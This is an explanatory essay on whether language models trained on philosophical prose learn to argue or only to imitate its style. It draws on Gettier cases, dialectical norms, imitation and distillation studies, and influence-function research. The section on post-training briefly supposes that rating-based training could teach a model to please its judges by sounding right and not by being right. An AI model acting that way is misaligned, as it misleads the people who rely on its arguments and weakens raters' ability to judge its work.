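# Do language models learn to argue from philosophical prose, or only to sound like it?

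## Philosophical argument and next-token training

Language models are neural networks that learn to predict text. The ones behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are first trained on trillions of words from websites, books and articles, including some philosophy. Philosophical prose often follows recognizable patterns: a critic describes a case that a proposed definition gets wrong, someone points out that two people who disagree are using one word in two senses, or someone grants a claim to show that it leads to an absurd conclusion. Today's models can write such passages on request, but researchers disagree about what this is evidence of. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey of the wider dispute, Millière and Buckner (2026) observe that one researcher will see real intelligence in the same system that another regards as a pattern matcher that produces fluent text. The narrower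 dispute about philosophy is whether a model has learned to argue or has learned to write the way people write when they argue.

### Three moves

Much philosophy consists of conceptual analysis, the attempt to state the conditions under which a concept such as knowledge or justice applies. Philosophers usually test an analysis by looking for a counterexample, a case that the proposed conditions get wrong. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026), a study in which language models took turns attacking and repairing definitions, takes its first example from Plato's *Republic*. Cephalus proposes that justice is paying one's debts. Socrates objects that if a man lends you a weapon while sane and wants it back when he is out of his mind, returning it would pay the debt but would not be just.

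The most famous modern counterexample comes from Gettier's (1963) *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, a paper of barely three pages. Gettier attacked the view that a person S knows a proposition P exactly when P is true, S believes P, and S is justified in believing P. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumed that if S is justified in believing P, deduces Q from P, and accepts Q as a result, then S is justified in believing Q.

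In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, but he knows neither fact. His conclusion is true and he has good grounds for believing it, but he does not know it, since the coins that make it true are in his own pocket and he counted the ones in Jones's. Gettier's second case has the same structure. Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford, and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, a city Smith picked at random. Jones does not own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Smith's belief is true because Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

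Both cases show that the three conditions are not sufficient for knowledge, but leave open whether each is necessary. To show that a set of conditions is insufficient, a critic needs a case in which all of them hold and the concept still does not apply. If the president had told Smith nothing, and Smith merely had a hunch about Jones, the first case would no longer meet this requirement. The job, the coins and the lucky ending would be the same, and Gettier's verdict could stay almost word for word. But Smith's belief would not be justified, so he would already lack knowledge under the definition.

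A distinction separates two senses, or two claims, that an argument has run together. Logicians call this mistake equivocation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a stock example: death is the end of life, and the end of life is happiness, so happiness and death must be the same thing. "End" can mean the point where something stops or the purpose it serves. The second premise is false if "end" means a stopping point, and the first is false if it means a purpose. Both may be true if the meaning changes between them, but then the conclusion does not follow. Distinctions can also resolve disputes. *Part Two*, a textbook chapter from University of Minnesota Libraries, reprints William James's solution to a quarrel about whether a man circling a tree goes around a squirrel on the trunk that keeps its belly towards him. He does if "going around" means passing to the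 squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it.

A distinction can be accurate but useless. For example, someone could respond to the argument about happiness by distinguishing legal death from biological death, but the argument fails at the same step whichever one its author meant.

The third move is the reductio ad absurdum, or reductio, which assumes a claim, derives something false or absurd from it, and rejects the claim for that reason. For example, if no statement is true, then that claim is not true either, because it is itself a statement. The claim implies its own denial, so we reject it.

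Even this tiny argument used a second premise, that the claim is one of the statements it is about, and a stubborn defender could drop that premise instead. This gap is general, because a contradiction shows only that a set of assumptions cannot all be true together. Dutilh Novaes (2022), in *Two Types of Refutation in Philosophical Argumentation*, finds the same limit in Socrates' refutations, which she reads as showing that a person's commitments are jointly incoherent without settling which one is at fault. A reductio therefore needs supporting premises that are harder to give up than its target, and an end point that the other side cannot happily accept. For example, someone might argue that animal suffering cannot matter morally because most farming would then be wrong, but many defenders of animals already believe that most farming is wrong.

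### The norms behind the moves

Dialectical norms are the standards by which people judge moves in an argument. The philosophers Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe built an influential account of them on commitment, meaning what a participant has taken on by speaking and can be held to. Their book *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) joins a strict, formal tradition of modelling dialogue to a more permissive one. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies* (1993), Walton treats commitment as something public that we infer from what people say and do in an exchange, and rejects the idea that it is a state of mind. A reader can therefore check whether a model has contradicted itself or ignored an objection without first deciding whether it believes anything.

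*The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion* (Krabbe, 1999) gives an example that shows how much depends on keeping track of commitments. Peter says that the fine skating weather is holding, because according to John the almanac says so. Olga asks what good the almanac is. Peter admits that it may not be much good and points to the weather reports instead. Olga then asks whether John can be trusted. Her question would be reasonable on its own, but it is irrelevant here because John mattered only as a witness to what the almanac says, and Peter has abandoned the argument based on it. Krabbe classes the question as a kind of straw man, an attack on a position the opponent does not hold.

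Olga's slip violates two norms, relevance and accuracy about the other side's claim, though a reply can violate one without the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of each. A sound proof that Calgary is not the biggest city in Canada is irrelevant to the claim that it is the fastest growing. The example of inaccuracy is an opponent who hears that industrialization causes global warming, replies that industrialization cannot cause every ill of mankind, and leaves the impression of having answered the claim.

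Another norm is consistency with one's own commitments. Krabbe describes a formal system of Charles Hamblin's in which a participant committed to both a statement and its negation must retract one as soon as the other side demands a resolution. In Krabbe's example, a man is asked whether he ever answers questions and says that he never does. He agrees that this was an answer, and has to change his answer to "sometimes".

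That retreat is also an instance of the last norm, concession when refuted. A person who never retracts anything, even under cogent arguments, would hardly qualify as a reasonable discussant, in Krabbe's view. Nor does he want retraction to be free, because someone who keeps withdrawing the statements that an opponent was building on can wreck the discussion. What refutation obliges a person to do is less clear-cut than it sounds. Dutilh Novaes sorts the possible responses with a scheme from the philosopher of mathematics Imre Lakatos:

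- Surrender: abandon the claim.
- Monster-barring: deny that the case is a genuine counterexample.
- Exception-barring: restrict the claim to a domain where it is safe.
- Lemma incorporation: find the hidden assumption that the case exposed and write it into the claim as a condition.

After 1963 most epistemologists tried to repair the analysis of knowledge by tightening the notion of justification or adding a fourth condition, and some later gave up on it. Dutilh Novaes thinks philosophers may sometimes have good reason to dismiss a counterexample as not genuine. Her example is a much-discussed case about a county full of fake barn fronts, which she finds too odd to tell us much about knowledge. So the norm requires people to give up or repair a refuted claim, but lets them dispute whether it has been refuted.

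All this assumes two parties, but a philosophy paper usually has one author. Dutilh Novaes connects the two cases by analysing deduction itself as a dialogue. *Elenchus* (2026), which describes a system in which a language model cross-examines a person's position, summarizes her account: a prover defends a claim, a skeptic challenges it, and different mixtures of cooperation and rivalry between them produce different logical properties. *Dialogue Types, Argumentation Schemes, and Mathematical Practice* (2020) connects this with Walton and Krabbe's framework by classing such exchanges as persuasion dialogues, since the two roles begin from a difference of opinion. The skeptic's strongest challenge is a counterexample, a situation in which the premises of a step hold and its conclusion does not. If no step has a counterexample, the argument is valid. An author working alone has to play both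 parts, and much of the standard phrasing of philosophy ("one might object that", "but suppose instead") marks where the skeptic speaks, though a writer can easily use those phrases without actually challenging the argument.

### What the training does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In next-token training, also called pretraining, the text already exists, and a loss measures how badly the model predicted it. For a text of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T the loss is

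L = − [ log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}) ]

Each term in the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, given all the tokens before it. Suppose the text is Gettier's and the next token is "know", in his statement that Smith does not know. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.9, the term is about 0.1 (with natural logarithms). If it gave a probability of 0.01, the term is about 4.6. Because the probabilities of successive tokens multiply, the sum of the terms equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the entire text. An optimization algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights to lower the loss across the whole body of text.

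The loss formula has no term for truth, validity or relevance. Rival views disagree about whether a network can keep lowering its loss on argumentative prose without coming to track those things. Millière and Buckner warn against settling the question by definition. They use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to minimize prediction error only predicts tokens and cannot reason. The inference fails because a training objective does not fully describe what the trained model does.

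Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training turns it into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers train it on chosen examples of requests and good responses. They also collect people's rankings of different responses and train the model to produce the kind people prefer. The most advanced models also learn to write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, often through rewards for results that a program can check, such as correct answers to math problems.

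In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of text that a person already wrote. When it is trained with rankings or checkable rewards, the model writes the text itself and is scored on the result. This could teach it to argue better than its sources do, but it could also teach it to please whoever judges it. A program can check a sum, but no program can certify that Smith lacks knowledge in Gettier's example. A person ranking two critiques may reward the one that is right or the one that only sounds right.

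### Surface style and argumentative competence

Surface style is the vocabulary, phrasing and layout typical of philosophical prose, whatever the quality of the argument. Argumentative competence is the ability to make moves that meet the dialectical norms, including in unfamiliar cases and in plain wording. Unfamiliar cases matter because a model can retell Gettier's story from memory, and plain wording matters because a good objection does not need to sound philosophical. For example, "He was right by luck, he'd counted the wrong man's coins" has almost no surface style but contains the central point of Gettier's argument. A text can have either property without the other, though most good philosophy papers have both.

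Competence in this sense concerns what a model can do, and some philosophers require more than that for reasoning. Millière and Buckner cite Paul Boghossian's condition that a thinker counts as inferring only if it takes the premises to justify the conclusion. Even if a model met every dialectical norm, that would not settle whether it met this condition.

Good arguments are hard to tell from bad imitations partly because they share most of their words. In Gettier's counterexample to the view that knowledge is justified true belief, Smith believes that Jones will get a job because the company's president assured him of it. If Smith had only a hunch, his belief would be unjustified and the counterexample would fail, but the text would differ by only a clause. People have the same trouble with each other's arguments. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation*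 (2021), one explanation of why fallacies succeed is that most of them have reasonable counterparts, which makes it difficult to recognize which version one has met.

A formula in a model's output doesn't prove imitation either. Linda Zagzebski, as Dutilh Novaes recounts, gave a recipe for refuting any analysis of knowledge that resembles the justified-true-belief analysis Gettier attacked. The philosopher starts with a justified false belief that also meets whatever extra condition the analysis adds, then alters the case so that the belief is true by luck. Following this recipe produces working counterexamples by rote. A reader has to check whether the particular case satisfies the conditions, which takes about as much philosophical work as writing it.

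Psychologists distinguish performance, what a subject does on a task, from competence, the underlying ability, and Millière and Buckner apply this distinction to models. A model can succeed for the wrong reasons, because its training text included the test or something like it, or because some shallow regularity correlates with the right answer. It can also fail for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

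Nearly every model that people use has had both kinds of training, so a sharp objection from one of them does not show whether the ability came from predicting philosophical prose, from the examples and rankings, or from rewards for correct mathematics that carried over. Comparing the model with its own base model is only of limited help, because a base model asked for an objection may continue the page with another question even if it could have found the objection.

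## The case that models learn only the style

Some critics hold that a model trained on philosophical prose learns the phrasing of argument but gains little or no ability to argue. The empirical version is that imitation picks up whatever is frequent and easy to see in the training text, and the quality of an argument is not frequent or easy to see. If so, better data or a different kind of training might solve the problem. The principled version is that conforming to a pattern differs in kind from following a norm, so no output, however good, could show that a model had acquired the norms of argument.

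### What imitation rewards

The pretraining loss gives no extra weight to the tokens on which an argument depends. Suppose a critic's objection is 300 tokens long and the model's average loss is 2 per token, for a total of 600. Suppose also that one token, "justified" or "unjustified", depends on whether the critic's case meets the definition under attack. A model that can't tell which word is right gives each a probability of one half, so its loss on that token is about 0.69. Learning to work out the answer every time would lower its total loss by about a tenth of one percent. Stock phrases such as "one might object" are much easier to learn, because they recur unchanged in thousands of texts, while the reasoning needed to choose the right word differs in each.

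Pretraining also rewards a model for predicting mistakes. If a training text contains a poor objection, the model does best by predicting it.

*AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (Wei Dai, 2024) gives reasons to expect AI to have more trouble with philosophy than with other subjects. Dai, who writes about AI safety, had been using Stable Diffusion, a program that makes pictures from descriptions. Such programs could produce attractive landscapes, but they drew hands with four or six fingers, or with two thumbs. Dai collected several explanations, including that hands take many poses and are often partly hidden by other objects. Hands are also tiny and blurred in most training pictures, and they may take up too little of the data for a network to devote much capacity to them.

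Dai thinks philosophy has the same handicaps. Good examples are scarce, a lot of unhelpful text is labeled "philosophy", and the subject is a small part of the training data. But anyone can see when a hand is wrong, its anatomy is well understood, and developers can always photograph more hands. Nobody can quickly produce more good philosophy, state the principles that make it good, or easily tell how well a model is doing at it. So models could still struggle with philosophy long after they stop getting hands wrong.

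One commenter asked what "scarce" meant. Plenty of well-drawn hands exist, and someone could pick them out if it were worth the effort. Good examples of philosophy might also exist and only need picking out, but if people can't tell good philosophy from bad, there may be none to pick. Dai gave some credence to each possibility. Someone replying to the EA Forum copy of Dai's post added that an admirer of Derrida and an analytic philosopher would each call the other's ideal model bad at philosophy. Dai's partial plan was to work out first what both traditions are doing, but Dai guessed that developers would filter the data by their own taste if that took too long. Single moves in an argument are easier to judge than philosophy as a whole. For example, someone who thinks the analysis of knowledge is a waste of time can still check whether Smith's belief is justified in the story about the coins.

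Another commenter, Wentworth, suspected that the landscapes were as bad as the hands and that people are just better at noticing errors in hands. If so, philosophy is probably more like the landscapes, because a page of argument can contain a mistake as serious as a sixth finger and still look fine to most readers.

The most optimistic commenter asked why ordinary training on the existing philosophical literature, with people rating the results, wouldn't be enough. Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* similarly considers it plausible that a machine can mimic whatever allows humans to know things about philosophy. The commenter also expected people to notice an incompetent model and refuse to give it any power. Dai was less sure that people would notice, and replied on the EA Forum that almost nobody trusted models to do philosophy at the time because they were so plainly bad at it. If models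 came to seem better without being much better, many more people might trust them, and it could be hard to change those people's minds.

Dai later reported that generated hands had improved a lot, but that the best models still could not count the fingers in a picture. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered ten for a picture with eight fingers, and ChatGPT 4o answered twelve. Two hands normally have ten fingers, so we would expect that answer from a model that relied on what hands are usually like. Drawing and counting are different tasks, though, so failure at one is weak evidence about the other.

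The counting has also improved. In August 2026 AGI Friday's *Fable Falls On Its Face* reported that GPT and Gemini now correctly counted the fingers on a hand they had miscounted a year before. Claude Fable 5 got it wrong in the newsletter's test, though a reader who tried it at every effort setting got correct counts. Two months earlier, Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* had found that Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could consistently solve many picture problems that the best models of 2025 could not, but that they reasoned about geometry only about as well as a young child. With pictures, then, models acquired the polish first and at least some of the understanding later. But Dai's point was that errors in philosophy are harder to spot than a wrong finger count.

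### Models that imitate other models

Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) studied imitation more directly in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* by training other language models on ChatGPT's answers. They used GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and two versions of LLaMA (7 and 13 billion), and trained them on up to 150 million tokens, mostly conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which, and rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

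The models trained to imitate ChatGPT learned its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator 81%. A second answer from ChatGPT did so 83% of the time. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. But the imitators did no better than before, and sometimes worse, on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after the training, while ChatGPT scored 31. When asked how one machine-learning method improves on another, the best imitator wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was completely wrong.

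But the same paper contains evidence that imitation can transfer some ability, provided the examples exercise that ability. When Gudibande and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter model on about 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT had written to resemble Natural Questions, its score rose from 20 to 27.

These models are now very old, so their scores are weak evidence of what a current model could learn in this way. The explanation from Gudibande and colleagues is more lasting. They think a model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, and that a modest amount of later training mainly helps it use them. This weakens the experiment as evidence for the style-only view, because pretraining is also imitation, on roughly a thousand times as much text.

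Other researchers had turned this idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that models learn nearly all their knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training teaches them which format to use. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely enough to settle whether the hypothesis is true. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tried to test it by training base models on growing numbers of worked solutions. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, but reasoning errors kept falling as the models saw thousands more.

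They also trained one copy of a model on 1,000 general chat examples and another on 1,000 math problems. The chat-trained copy got 14.7% of test problems right and the math-trained copy 46.5%, but GPT-4o, as the judge, preferred the chat-trained copy's answers on 84.4% of the problems and the math-trained copy's on 0.24%. The judge didn't always favor style. On factual questions that took several steps, it preferred the more accurate model by 57% to 20%. Still, the math result suggests ratings may be an unreliable measure of argument, because arithmetic is much easier to check than a philosophical objection. Expert philosophers can be misled too, and often mistook the answers of a model trained on Daniel Dennett's writings for his own.

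More recent work studies distillation, in which a smaller student model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger teacher. In *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, which tends to write more on problems that take people longer. The correlation between its reasoning length and human response times was 0.64. For six students the correlation averaged 0.34, down from 0.53 for the same models before distillation. The students wrote more on easy and hard problems alike, by a factor of about 2.44. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the training signal. A student gets the same credit for copying filler as for copying a crucial step, whereas the teacher learned by reinforcement, which rewards a long chain of reasoning only if it leads to a right answer.

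They call the result a "cargo cult", but their own accuracy figures don't fit that label well. The students' average accuracy rose from 85.7% before distillation to 90.0% after it. On syllogisms it rose from 83.9% to 96.4%, and the smallest model went from 50.0% to 81.2%. So the students lost the teacher's ability to match effort to the problem but still got better at logic. It is less clear that they learned the teacher's reasoning, because Millière and Buckner report other experiments showing that training on invalid or nonsensical reasoning can also improve a model's answers.

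Student models copy their teachers' habits very closely. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model that backtracked on its own reasoning 11.9 times per thousand tokens was trained on 40,000 pieces of reasoning with only 0.23 backtracks per thousand. Afterwards it backtracked 0.27 times per thousand. Backtracking is very similar to taking back a refuted step, which is one of the dialectical norms, and here its visible frequency depended on what the training text looked like. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), however, found that distillation made a student concentrate its attention (the weight a model gives to earlier parts of a text) on more of the same key sentences as its teacher. That suggests the student inherits more than wording, but the check was small, with one pair of models, and attention is only indirect evidence of how a model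 reasons.

All this supports a weaker claim than the style-only view. Imitation produces style early and with little training, and produces ability more slowly, when the examples require it. Dai's comparison casts doubt on whether philosophical text requires that ability often enough.

### Pattern matching

A broader thesis is that language models never reason, about philosophy or anything else, and only match statistical patterns. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, argues for it by describing a model as a Markov kernel, a function κ that takes a context x and returns a probability for every possible next token. If the model were logical, two conditions would hold:

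- Rewriting the context in a way that preserves its logic, from x to t(x), would barely change the output. The distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) would be at most some small number ε.
- If y follows from x by a rule of logic, the model would almost always produce it. The probability κ(y | x) would be at least 1 − δ, for some small δ.

A model's verdict on Gettier's first case shouldn't change if Smith becomes Lopez and the coins become buttons. Nothing in the training objective enforces this consistency. The model matches the distribution of its training text, and any consistency it shows is a regularity picked up from that text. Højer would therefore replace the word "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistician's sense.

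However, the lack of a guarantee doesn't show that models lack the ability. A program that reads a short proof and prints "valid" or "invalid" is also a function from contexts to probabilities, and it can be perfectly logical. Knowing that a model is a kernel isn't enough to determine how large ε and δ are, so researchers have to measure them. Concluding from that description alone that a model can't argue is close to the redescription fallacy that Millière and Buckner warn against.

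They also describe better and worse forms of the pattern-matching view. In the crudest form, a model retrieves stored text, like a machine Ned Block imagined that converses by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Models do memorize some passages, but they also write text that appears nowhere in their training data. A more careful skeptic says that models interpolate, succeeding on problems close to their training examples and failing on problems further away. The evidence is that models able to solve advanced math problems can wrongly answer a variant of the old question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers, and that models sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

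Interpolation has become harder to defend as a general account. AGI Friday mentions that Fable had just resolved the Jacobian conjecture, an old open problem about polynomials. The training text contained no solution for it to stay close to. A skeptic could reply that the proof technique was close to known ones, but unless "close" is defined before the test, no success can count against the theory. Still, the mathematical results don't automatically carry over to philosophy, because philosophical arguments are much harder to check.

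### Conforming to a pattern and following a norm

None of these experiments bears on the principled version of the argument. Suppose a model makes a thousand sound objections to a thousand definitions. Its record fits both the rule "describe a case that meets the definition's conditions but falls outside the concept" and the rule "describe a case that philosophers would accept as doing that". The two rules differ only where philosophers would be wrong, so further objections that philosophers rightly accept wouldn't show which rule the model had learned.

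A related argument starts from the fact that someone who follows a norm can misapply it and be at fault by the norm's own standard. In pretraining, the only error is to predict something other than what the author wrote. If the author made a bad objection and the model expected a good one, the model has made an error. Pretraining therefore has no standard by which an objection can be wrong rather than just unexpected.

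Arguments of this type go back to Wittgenstein's later work, on which following a rule belongs to a community that treats some behavior as correct and some as incorrect. Natarajan (2024), in *Does Content Effect in LLMs Point to Genuine Reasoning?*, applies them to language models with the help of criteria from the philosopher Diane Proudfoot. A quasi rule-follower behaves as if following a rule. A genuine one also understands what she is doing, and must meet three conditions:

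- Social environment: she acts among others who count some of what she does as right and some as wrong.
- Normative weight: she gives 5 as the square root of 25 because it is correct, and not as a lucky guess.
- Prescriptive training: others have taught her by example, reward or punishment.

Natarajan grants that models meet the social and training conditions. People prompt them and respond to their answers, while the loss and human ratings serve as punishment and reward. The remaining condition is normative weight. One possible sign of it is what psychologists call a content effect. Models, like people, reason better about realistic rules (skydivers must have parachutes) than about arbitrary ones. This might mean that a model gives weight to what its society holds to be true, or the effect might just be copied from human text.

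Natarajan imagines Medieval Chinchilla, a language model built in the Middle Ages from the texts of the time. It completes "The Earth is" with "flat". Galileo types in his evidence that the planets circle the sun, but the model's answers don't change, because it has learned to reproduce existing beliefs. He then edits the model to put the sun at the center, but it still outputs that the sun revolves around the Earth, because the edit doesn't spread to the beliefs that depend on it. Natarajan concludes that a model cannot question its training data, and so cannot in principle give weight to what is true. Natarajan reports that Proudfoot held a milder view, that practical obstacles made a rule-following machine unlikely.

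The thought experiment stipulates what the model will do, but real models can be tested. Raghavendra and colleagues took 100 news events from after a model's pretraining data ended and found that training in multistep reasoning made the model much better at absorbing such facts and using them to answer further questions. The failure of edits to spread has better support, from a 2024 study by Peter Hase and colleagues that Natarajan cites. But that finding is about how models respond to a particular kind of tampering, and later models or methods could do better, so it can't support a conclusion about what is possible in principle.

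### Would human students pass?

Philosophy students also learn from examples, imitate what they read, and adjust to what earns good grades. Some write "one might object" well before they can think of a good objection. Even a thousand sound objections from a student would fit the rule "say what the professor would accept" as well as the real norm. If a finite record can never show that a model has acquired a norm, it can't show this about a student either.

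A defender of the principled version could answer that the student treats her answers as correct or incorrect, and the model doesn't. But a teacher's only evidence of this is the student's behavior. The student withdraws a claim when someone produces a real counterexample, keeps it when the counterexample is bad, and spots the same mistake in a classmate's paper. If this behavior is evidence of normative weight in a student, it is at least some evidence of it in a model.

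The defender's best remaining reply is that teachers don't rely on behavior alone. They know from their own experience what it is to see that an argument fails, and students are the same kind of creature as they are. This is a fair reason to be more cautious about models, but it doesn't show that models lack the norm, and it doesn't depend on their having learned from patterns.

Lapses in reasoning don't settle the matter either, because people have them too, and hardly anyone concludes that people only match patterns. According to Millière and Buckner, people are more likely to accept an invalid syllogism when they find its conclusion believable. People also do better on a standard test of if-then reasoning when it is about catching underage drinkers than when it is about letters and numbers.

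The principled version therefore doesn't settle most of the practical question, since a quasi rule-follower could still be fully competent at arguing. Experiments can test whether a model gives up a refuted claim but keeps a sound one under the same pressure, and whether its verdict on a counterexample stays the same when the names and vocabulary change. The empirical version predicts that models will do noticeably worse on such tests when they can't rely on familiar cases and stock phrases. It also predicts that the gap between what raters like and what is right will be widest where arguments are hardest to check.

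## The case that models learn to argue

The opposing view starts from the same training objective. Arguments are easier to predict for someone who can follow them, so a network that keeps getting better at predicting arguments should eventually have to track which conclusions follow from which premises. For example, readers won't expect Gettier to conclude that Smith lacks knowledge until they see that Smith's justified true belief rests on counting the wrong man's coins.

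### What following an argument is worth

An invented example shows how much a model could gain. Suppose a passage of 1,000 tokens presents a counterexample, and a model's average loss on it is 2 nats per token, or 2,000 nats in total. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural ones.) Suppose also that 20 of the tokens depend on seeing why the counterexample works. They might belong to the verdict, the explanation of it, and the repair that the author goes on to propose. A model that misses the point gives each of these tokens a probability of 0.2, and a model that gets it gives each 0.6. The second model saves

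20 × (ln 0.6 − ln 0.2) = 20 × ln 3 ≈ 22 nats

which is about 1% of the loss.

Someone who thinks models learn only the style can point out that this saving is small. If learning the vocabulary and stock phrases of philosophy had already cut the average loss from 2.3 nats to 2, that would have saved 300 nats, nearly 14 times as much. The phrases are also easier to learn.

But a model can only learn the phrases once. After that, it can still save the 22 nats by following the counterexample. Those nats are more than 1% of what is left to learn, because no model could eliminate most of the remaining loss. For example, nobody could have predicted that Gettier would choose ten coins rather than nine. If only 200 of the 2,000 nats were learnable, following the counterexample would account for 11% of them. The same ability would also help a model predict mathematical proofs, court judgments and arguments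 on internet forums, so the incentive to learn it doesn't come from philosophy alone.

A skeptic could reply that there are easier ways to reach 0.6. The definition usually fails in stories about Smith, so a model could guess the verdict from the genre. Suppose that critics' cases succeed 60% of the time in the training text. A model that always gives success a probability of 0.6 has an average loss of 0.67 nats on the verdict, while a model that can tell good cases from bad ones, and gives the right verdict a probability of 0.9, has a loss of 0.11. Guessing from the genre helps, but most of the possible reduction in loss comes from telling good cases from bad ones.

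Pretraining also rewards a model for predicting authors' mistakes, which seems to count against this argument. But published mistakes often attract replies, and it is hard to predict a good reply without identifying the mistake.

A model would therefore lower its loss by learning to follow arguments, but it might not learn to, because the network might be too small or training might stop too early.

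### Training on arguments

Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) directly tested whether models learn to argue in *Critical Thinking for Language Models*. They trained three versions of GPT-2, with 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, by ordinary next-token prediction on short arguments generated by a program from logical templates. The arguments were all valid and mostly silly. In one, every workmate of Brad is a classmate of James, and no classmate of James is a classmate of Theodore, so no workmate of Brad is a classmate of Theodore.

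The templates covered 71 forms of argument, but some of the models saw only three. One form applies a general rule to a case, another chains two rules together, and the third is contraposition, which turns "every F is a G" into "whatever is not a G is not an F". Other models saw eight forms. Betz and colleagues then asked the models to complete the conclusions of arguments in forms they had not trained on. The results for the largest version, in percent, were:

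| | Before training | New forms | New forms and new subject matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final term correct | 21.4 | 85.4 | 69.4 |
| Whole ending correct, including any "not" | 10.7 | 60.3 | 45.8 |
| Exact opposite of the correct ending | 1.5 | 16.9 | 22.1 |

Part of the large gain in the first row could come from format. Conclusions in the training texts always end with a term from the premises, and a model can learn this without learning any logic. The other rows are a better test. On new subject matter, the models gave the exact opposite of the right conclusion about half as often as they gave the right one. Betz and colleagues also found that new forms were hardest when they involved negation.

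They then wrote an unfinished argument by hand: every philosopher is mortal, Hermes is not mortal, therefore Hermes... The largest model answered "is not a philosopher" twice in 100 tries before training, and all 100 times after training on only three forms of argument. The smallest model, trained on the same texts, gave the right answer only twice. Its wrong answers included that Hermes is not a critic, and that he is not an infrequent user of Neutrogena shampoo. The same texts taught the small model little more than the phrasing, but taught the large one, which is still far smaller than today's models, a pattern of inference it could use elsewhere.

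The new skill carried over to only some other tests. Scores on a general test of inference rose by 5 to 17 percentage points, depending on model size. But the models got no better at picking out the unstated premise of an everyday argument, or at the critical-thinking questions in China's civil service exam.

Six years later, *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026), which Betz co-wrote, returned to the missing-premise test with larger models and more realistic arguments. The team collected about 3,000 arguments from debate handbooks, newspaper columns and other sources, though language models had written more than half. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reconstructed each argument by listing its premises and conclusion. The original texts had left about 41% of these premises unstated. Training on the reconstructions raised one chat model's score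 on the missing-premise test from 71.7% to 73.8% and another's from 70.0% to 74.3%, with no practice on the test itself.

Ryu and colleagues also trained base models on either the argument texts alone or the reconstructions, then trained them further on each of seven tests of critical thinking. The reconstructions improved the scores of both the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models on all seven tests. The texts alone helped the smaller model on six tests but the larger one on only three. Training on argumentative prose therefore helped, but less reliably than training on explanations of how the arguments work. Philosophers spell out each other's arguments more often than newspaper columnists do, so philosophical prose might be better training material than these texts were, but Ryu and colleagues didn't test that.

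### Tracing answers to the training text

Researchers can also start from a trained model's answers and look for the training texts that influenced them. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training, without retraining the model for each document. For each model, they ranked 5 million documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions were simple mathematics, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7 or finding the slope of a line through two points.

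If a model were looking up stored answers, documents containing the answer should rank among the most influential. Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the top 500 documents for 55% of the smaller model's factual questions and 30% of the larger model's. For the reasoning questions, they found it twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. Lower-ranked documents contained intermediate results for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the answers weren't simply missing from the data.

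The documents that most influenced the models' answers to the slope questions often explained how to calculate a slope, in formulas or code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope question also tended to influence answers to others with different numbers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models had learned procedures from these documents and were applying them to new cases.

The equivalent in philosophy would be a model whose new counterexamples depended more on passages like Zagzebski's recipe for refuting analyses of knowledge than on Gettier's own stories. But Ruis and colleagues tested only easy mathematics, looked at a small sample of the pretraining text, and left out the later training on instructions.

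Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) have since questioned the method in *Under the Influence*. They point out that earlier work, including the study by Ruis and colleagues, had not verified that the examples influence functions rank highly have the property that matters. They trained small models with and without particular kinds of sentences, such as those with "himself" or "herself", and checked whether influence functions could pick out the sentences that had taught the model the grammar. The highly ranked examples were relevant on average, but did not always contain that grammar.

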